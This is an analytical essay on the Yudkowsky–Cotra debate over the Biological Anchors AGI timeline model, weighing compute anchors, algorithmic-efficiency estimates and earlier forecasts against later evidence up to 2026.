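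This defends a late limit well, but the median less well. To get from when AGI would be affordable to when it would be built, Cotra judged that the factors her model leaves out roughly cancel. One of those factors is the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky says nobody can graph. The case for an early limit is weaker still. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put more than 50% on AGI by 2036, but a model of one route that needs a lot of computing can't rule out another that needs much less. He partly accepts this in the reply, where he says that Bio Anchors gives people who expect AGI soon on other grounds no positive reason to change their minds.

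Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented under Yudkowsky's essay, defended focusing on computing power, which is easy to measure. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few orders of magnitude. Extra computing also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments. He argued that a forecast should therefore use computing, labour and time, but give computing "pride of place" as the input that has changed most.

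Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces steadily better algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge. Shulman answered that running old and new software on old and new machines can separate the contributions of software and hardware, and that these tests tend to show that hardware contributed more. If he is right, computing is the best single thing to measure, though the amount AGI needs is still unknown.

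Daniel Kokotajlo used Cotra's report without its six anchors. He entered his own guess at the computation needed and kept the rest of the model, which he thought was the best framework available. A user who does this can accept much of Yudkowsky's criticism of estimates based on biology. But the forecast then depends mostly on the guess, and another commenter replied that nobody has reliable information about that number.

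### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks it is as silly to draw conclusions about AGI from the brain's computation as from its power use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He says people see the absurdity in the case of power because they know how differently brains and chips use it, but they know too little about how brains use computation, or how a future AGI would, to see the same problem in that case.

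Karnofsky's reply lists the conditions that would make power consumption a fair anchor. We would need a way to count only the power that does useful computing, AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, and machines would have to be just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power consumption. They would also have to be starting to succeed at things like vision and speech, having shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. Finally, no better measure could be available. If all this were true, he would want to see a Bio Anchors report about watts. He thinks computation comes close to meeting these conditions in reality.

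He seems right that the two cases differ. Developers had found that giving a neural network more computation in training made it better, whereas giving a program more electricity doesn't improve it. But this trend shows only that more computation helps, not how many machine operations it would take to match the brain's. Yudkowsky has reasons to think machines could need far fewer. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel many things that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence. He also puts the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum.

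One commenter disputed the energy figure and argued that biology is close to the physical limits, since cells waste very little energy when they copy DNA. Another pointed out that this is irrelevant, because a brain can be energy-efficient and still run an inefficient algorithm. Karnofsky accepted that far more efficient software is possible in principle, but wouldn't bet on the first AGI being well over 100 times as efficient as a brain if it arrives within decades.

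### Old algorithms with more computing

The report does account for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky checks this against history. The fifteen years from 2006 to 2021 allow five halvings at three years each, or six at two and a half. That would make algorithms 32 to 64 times as efficient, so he uses a round figure of 50. If this rate is right, the methods of 2006 should match anything deep learning achieved in 2021 when given 50 times the computing, and should have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing that AlphaGo used.

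He considers this absurd. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep, and had no standard way of turning much more computing into much better results. The team that won a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Training one large model instead, as a team might today, wouldn't have worked then.

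Cotra answered in a comment that "compute requirements" in her report means the computing a team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, would buy if they began work on a task in a given year. They would have two to five years, could buy any amount of computing, data and unskilled labour at that year's prices, and would follow the best plan they could come up with. A team that started in 2006 could therefore invent new methods along the way. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years early with significantly more computing, but she wasn't sure how much more.

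Her definition answers the criticism that the model assumes algorithms stay as they were in 2006. It also makes the halving rate very hard to test, because nobody can observe what an imaginary team with unlimited money would have invented.

Paul Christiano had made a more measurable comparison, between Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, and Stockfish 8, a modern engine that doesn't use neural networks. Modern software could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less computing. Modern hardware would have made the same victory far more than 1,000 times cheaper, so by this measure hardware mattered more. Cotra says her report grew out of Open Philanthropy's discussions with two technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, but that the conclusions are hers.

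The answer reverses if one asks instead how to reach the standard of 2015. Software then looks far more important, because the old program hardly improves however much computing it gets. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested a general explanation in which each algorithm has a range where more computing helps, and beyond that range it helps much less. In his account, old and new algorithms perform similarly on small machines, and the new ones mainly extend the range.

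If gains depend on scale in this way, no single halving rate applies to every task. In 2021 nobody had an algorithm known to reach AGI, so AGI resembles the 2015 question more than the 1995 one, and this favours Yudkowsky. Cotra's report allows separately for breakthroughs that make a practically impossible task feasible, but she had to guess how likely they were.

### Is the estimate at least an upper bound?

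A soft upper bound is a date by which AGI will probably arrive, or an amount of computing that will probably be enough to build it, because someone may find a method that needs less computing but is unlikely to need one that takes more. Yudkowsky denies that Bio Anchors provides such a bound. He says the design it describes might not produce human-level intelligence at any size, and he suspected that GPT-type systems would stall. But he also says its estimate is predictably too late, because people will find methods that need less computing.

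Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that he can't claim both that the brute-force route may fail and that the estimate is too late. If the route works and others that need less computing will appear, the estimate is a soft upper bound. If the route may not work, AGI could need even more computing than the report estimates, and nobody can say in advance that the estimate is too late. Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice to that" and revises his position to say that we can learn very little from the biological estimate about when AGI will arrive, and that, separately, his own model implies the report's dates are too late.

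The revised position is consistent, but the second claim depends on a model he doesn't set out. He offers an argument for readers who insist on using biology. In 1960, given unlimited computing, the known way to build a mind with the fewest operations might have been to rerun evolution, which he estimates would take 10⁴³. He reckons that gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, then brought the requirement ten orders of magnitude closer to the computation needed to run a single brain, and that later discoveries should bring it closer still. He calls this a clever argument for people who are making a mistake anyway. But it treats evolution's total as an upper limit, which is close to the kind of bound he had refused to accept.

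In his reply, Karnofsky says the remaining disagreement is about whether the brute-force route would work. He doesn't expect the exact GPT design to be enough, but thinks something not too far from it probably would be, given decades of further innovation. He also can't see how evolution's computation could be irrelevant, since human engineers should be able to use computation at least as well as natural selection did. But the evolution anchor may be too low as a ceiling, because it counts only the computation inside brains. A computer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment, which could add many orders of magnitude.

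A commenter on Karnofsky's reply raised what may be a better objection to the bound, arguing that plentiful computing doesn't help unless developers also have data or simulated environments that can teach the right skills. Nobody knew what those would look like for AGI. Karnofsky called this one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors, stronger than the ones Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He answered that developers would have decades and a lot of money to solve the problem, and that AI systems might learn by competing with each other, as our ancestors did.

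### Does doubting yourself make AGI later?

Another character in the dialogue, Humbali, keeps asking Yudkowsky what happens if he is wrong. Humbali argues that someone who expects AGI well before 2050 has a low-entropy forecast, meaning one that concentrates a lot of probability in a few years. According to Humbali, anyone who admits they may be mistaken should spread their forecast out, which moves the median later.

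Yudkowsky asks readers to find the error before he gives his answer. Suppose somebody reasons that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so it will probably take about as long again. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away is very spread out and sounds modest. But if the chance is the same every year, there is only about a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next thousand years. Even Humbali finds it overconfident to be that sure that nobody will build AGI in that time.

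Spreading out a forecast can also make its median earlier, so a more spread-out forecast isn't automatically a humbler one. As one commenter noted, someone could take probability from the peak around 2050 in Cotra's forecast and move it to the next few years, when she considered AGI unlikely. The result would be more spread out and would put AGI sooner.

Several commenters said that a forecast already includes the forecaster's uncertainty, so being reminded that one might be wrong is no reason to change it. Someone who discovers a particular mistake should move back towards what they would have believed without it, which may mean an earlier or a later date. Humbali assumes that everyone starts from a median about thirty years away, which is the point in dispute.

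Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy doesn't argue like Humbali, but Karnofsky does something that looks similar. Karnofsky would normally translate "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" into a 60 to 65% chance. For transformative AI by 2060, he lowers this to 50% because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. Doubt alone wouldn't justify this adjustment, but it is reasonable if it reflects evidence, such as how rarely anything has transformed the world on that scale.

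A reader of Karnofsky's reply added that the burden of proof may fall on the other side when deciding what to do, since preparing too early usually does less harm than being caught unprepared. Karnofsky agreed. He said his median estimate was about forty years away, but he often acted as though it were only ten to fifteen.

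## Did earlier forecasts of this kind fail, and how have both sides fared since?

Yudkowsky subtitled *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* "The Trick That Never Works", and most of his evidence for "never" is a handful of forecasts from 1988 to 2006. Some have clearly failed. The target dates of others haven't passed yet, and people disagree about what the most important one predicted.

### Moravec and the other early forecasters

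In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec used the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that a whole brain does about 10¹³ operations per second. Extending the trend in computer hardware, he concluded that a supercomputer would reach this speed by about 2010. In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec expected AGI at the same time. The hardware arrived in 2008, but AGI didn't come with it.

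Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train one. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. A machine that does 10¹³ operations a second would have needed more than 300 years to train it, and GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI. Yudkowsky doesn't blame Moravec for the omission. Chess programs in 1988 needed little or no training, so Moravec had no way of knowing what he was leaving out.

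Paul Christiano thought this account of Moravec was uncharitable. In the passage Yudkowsky seemed to rely on, Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would catch up by 2030. Christiano took Moravec to expect transformative effects somewhere between those dates, with wide error bars. Another commenter quoted "Human equivalence in 40 years" from page 68, which would mean 2028. A third skimmed the book and thought the forty years referred only to hardware, though Moravec also seemed to say that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

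Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have revised his argument by 1998, after seeing his earlier date become less likely over ten years. That could explain the later dates in Moravec's 1998 writing, but not the ones in the 1988 book.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argues that the forecast was impressive even if Moravec meant 2010 to 2020, because nobody in 1988 had a roadmap to AGI and most people assumed it was too remote to think about. He thinks it should look even better to Yudkowsky, whose median date for AGI he infers is between 2025 and 2040. This is a reasonable standard for judging whether Moravec was right to take AGI seriously, but the forecast would be less impressive to someone who had relied on its dates, for example by planning a career around AGI arriving in 2010.

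The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That was too optimistic about hardware, since the best consumer graphics card of 2023 cost about $1,600 and did roughly 8 × 10¹³ standard operations per second, over 200 times fewer. His well-known date for human-level AI, 2029, hasn't passed. At the time, Yudkowsky objected instead to Kurzweil's expectation that computing would keep improving at its usual pace for decades after machines equalled people. He asked Kurzweil at a talk why thousands of years' worth of machine research wouldn't speed it up. Kurzweil replied that the machines' research was what would keep the trend going.

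Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range has four years left. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to leave humanity behind was 2020, and he predicted a nanotechnology war before 2015. Both of his predictions were wrong. He mentions the episode reluctantly, because he dislikes people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better.

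So "never works" is too strong. The forecasts for 2010 and 2020 failed, but three others could still prove right, if one accepts the later reading of Moravec. Yudkowsky would say that a wide enough range can contain the right date by coincidence, and that when several forecasters guess at the same event, one of them is likely to land near it. A commenter on his essay made the better objection that a method can only be called a failure in comparison with another. The essay doesn't name one that did better over the same decades.

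### Always thirty years away

Platt's law is Charles Platt's half-joking rule that people always put strong AI thirty years in the future. In 2020, Cotra's median forecast was about thirty years away, and Yudkowsky suggested that a model with enough adjustable inputs had simply produced the number that sounds reasonable.

Matthew Barnett posted a chart of past forecasts collected by AI Impacts and thought Platt's law held up well for something said half in jest. Another commenter put the median for forecasts made since 1994 at about 35 years and saw hardly any usable data from before then. Karnofsky disagreed with Barnett because he thought a trend line through the same points wouldn't follow the law closely and would put AGI more than thirty years out. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had read Cotra's report and settled on fifteen years or less, so people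 could use her method without arriving at thirty years.

Even a perfect match would not make every forecast wrong, since someone who says "thirty years" every year will be right exactly once. If AGI arrives around 2030, that forecast was right when made in 2000 but put AGI twenty years too late when made in 2020. The main worry is that such forecasters aren't responding to evidence, and the way to check is to look at where Cotra's numbers came from.

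### What went wrong in Cotra's report

Cotra shortened her timelines before ChatGPT appeared. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote scientist can do. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most of AI research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon supply the remaining abilities. She also thought such a system could learn mostly from short tasks, which makes training cheaper.

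One new finding pushed Cotra's model the other way, toward a later date. Her report assumed that a network with N parameters needs training data in proportion to N^0.8. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments suggested that the best use of a given amount of computing is to increase the data in proportion to N. Cotra's model bases the network's size on the brain, so more data per parameter meant more computing. But DeepMind had found a way to train good models with less computing, which is a strange reason to expect AGI later. Yudkowsky's objection to anchoring on the brain seems right in this case.

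In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. According to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's model. The table gives the expected and actual yearly growth factor for each quantity. Effective compute is the computation available multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

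| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation available | about 2.8 times (implied by the other two) | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

These rates multiply, so the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. Algorithms then account for about three-quarters of the error.

Suppose AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run of 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, closing the gap takes log(10¹²) ÷ log(3.6), or about 22 years, until 2042. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, closing the gap takes about 12 years, until 2032. Cotra's actual model doesn't produce these dates, because it spreads its probability over many possible requirements and limits how far growth can go. But when Crox put Epoch's figures into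 Davidson's model, the result was 2030.

The argument over anchors mattered less than both sides thought in 2021, because a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the model's result.

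Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on transformative AI. Alexander says later research suggested that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where people haven't yet found the easy gains. Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* were already questioning her rate in 2022, and one had heard that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

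This is some evidence about whether Cotra's inputs were skewed towards thirty years. She did adjust the rate in a way that made the date later, and admitted that there was "massive room for judgment". But she knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress. In the illustration above, closing the gap would still have taken about 18 years with the unadjusted figure of 16 months, so her adjustment explains little more than a third of the ten-year error, and most of the error came from the evidence available in 2020.

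The true rate is still uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, twice Epoch's figure. At that rate, and with computation growing 3.6-fold a year, the same gap would close in nine years.

Cotra did much better on spending. A commenter on Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that she had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025. In 2022 superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

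The model failed in its treatment of the growth of knowledge, the thing Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. Alexander's lesson, that misjudging one parameter can ruin the whole project, is very close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2021. But Yudkowsky also said the model was beyond repair, and correcting two numbers was enough to make it agree with mainstream forecasts in 2026. That agreement is weaker support for the repaired model than it looks, because AGI hasn't arrived and the 2026 forecasters aren't an independent check, having watched the same rapid progress that Epoch measured.

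One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post still finds Cotra's date of 2050 reasonable, given her definition of transformative AI. It requires software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year. The commenter's own median is about 2045.

### How Yudkowsky's predictions have done

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Cotra's timeline was too long, and most people in the field now agree. In December 2025 he summarised his position as "You don't know, I don't know", plus a direction of error for anyone who insisted on one. He also says he has long told people to stop trading timelines as if they were astrological signs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, likewise treats the arrival of superintelligence as predictable, but not its date.

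Yudkowsky has nevertheless given a few dates. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that AGI would take surprisingly long, and that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. A commenter generously read this as a median of late 2028, and estimated that Cotra's 2020 median for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone would have been about 2056. By those figures, Yudkowsky will have been closer if such an AI arrives before about 2042. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, because Yudkowsky had seen two more years of progress, and perhaps also to Yudkowsky, because he was half joking.

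His most specific technical guess was that a GPT model scaled up to Cotra's estimate for a brain, and trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. It might behave as he imagined GPT-4 would, "but not much better". As a prediction of where language models would be five years later, this was badly wrong. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

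Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that developers didn't get there by scaling GPT-3 alone. Developers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its reasoning leads to a correct answer, and let models think for longer before answering. Alexander sees a 2024 bend in the trend for the length of tasks AI can complete, and connects it with this extra thinking time. The 2022 tweet also said that scaling ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI.

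But reasoning models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and Alexander doesn't think the change was as fundamental as the one Yudkowsky seemed to predict. Todd lists ordinary pretraining, the method behind GPT-3, as one of four sources of progress that have kept working. Strictly speaking, nobody has tested Yudkowsky's guess, because no publicly known model comes close to the 300 trillion parameters in Cotra's estimate.

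Yudkowsky's essay contains a lower standard, which he meets more easily. His example of a possible improvement was mixture-of-experts, which splits a network into parts and uses only some of them at a time. He said this would still count as deep learning but would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Algorithms have improved much faster than that. He didn't expect mixture-of-experts itself to succeed, but it is now common in leading models. Reasoning training can count as the new method he expected by this lower standard, though it doesn't look much like the invention of gradient descent, and almost any run of quick improvements could count too.

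Yudkowsky had also allowed that AGI might not require a new method. If it came soon enough, he wrote, deep learning might still be the leading approach, but Cotra's date would be wrong anyway. Alexander credits him for this reasoning. It includes a testable prediction that AGI will arrive before 2050, though little could prove him wrong before then.

Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagree about how smoothly AI improves, made a cleaner test when they gave odds on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expects more sudden jumps, said 16%, and Christiano said 8%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky gave this twice the probability, so someone who had found the two men equally credible should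 now favour him by two to one. But both thought it unlikely, and their forecasts were much closer to each other than to the outcome.

The dispute later turned to funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that a median forecast of thirty years to AGI had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants, and asked for evidence that anyone who expected AGI sooner had held real power over them before ChatGPT. One person replied that many staff expected AGI in under thirty years, and that most of the AI safety money probably went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios. Someone who helped build Davidson's model said its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. These are recollections by people close to the organisation, but they suggest that Cotra's median was a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy did.

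### Was the timing unpredictable, or were the forecasts just late?

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and it could do so in April.

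Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if the supply of computing and researchers grows more slowly. Todd says company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, and that it would have worked well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

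Forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. If nobody could forecast AI at all, their errors should have fallen about equally on both sides, and forecasters can correct a consistent error. Todd found that he had given too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024, and says his forecasts improved after he fixed this at the end of 2025. But forecasters who all miss the same acceleration share one mistake, so counting them separately adds little evidence. If progress slowed, the same correction would make them overestimate it.

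Mathematics is a better example for Yudkowsky. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. This closely matches Yudkowsky's claim that a breakthrough can look decades away two years before it happens. Unlike Wilbur Wright's remark, the 2054 estimate comes from a large survey taken before the breakthrough.

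Some people did better with longer-range forecasts. According to a participant in a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight staff members gave median AGI dates ranging from 2024 to 2079, five of them between 2032 and 2035. That cluster looks good in 2026. But some leading researchers were arguing that AGI was five years away, and nobody in 2017 could have known which group to believe.

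Most of Todd's evidence concerns test scores and revenue, which forecasters can measure as they go. It shows that people could have predicted both better by trusting recent trends, but it can't show how high a system must score to count as AGI, which is the number Yudkowsky said was missing. Forecasters haven't underestimated AI's effect on the economy so far, since most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.
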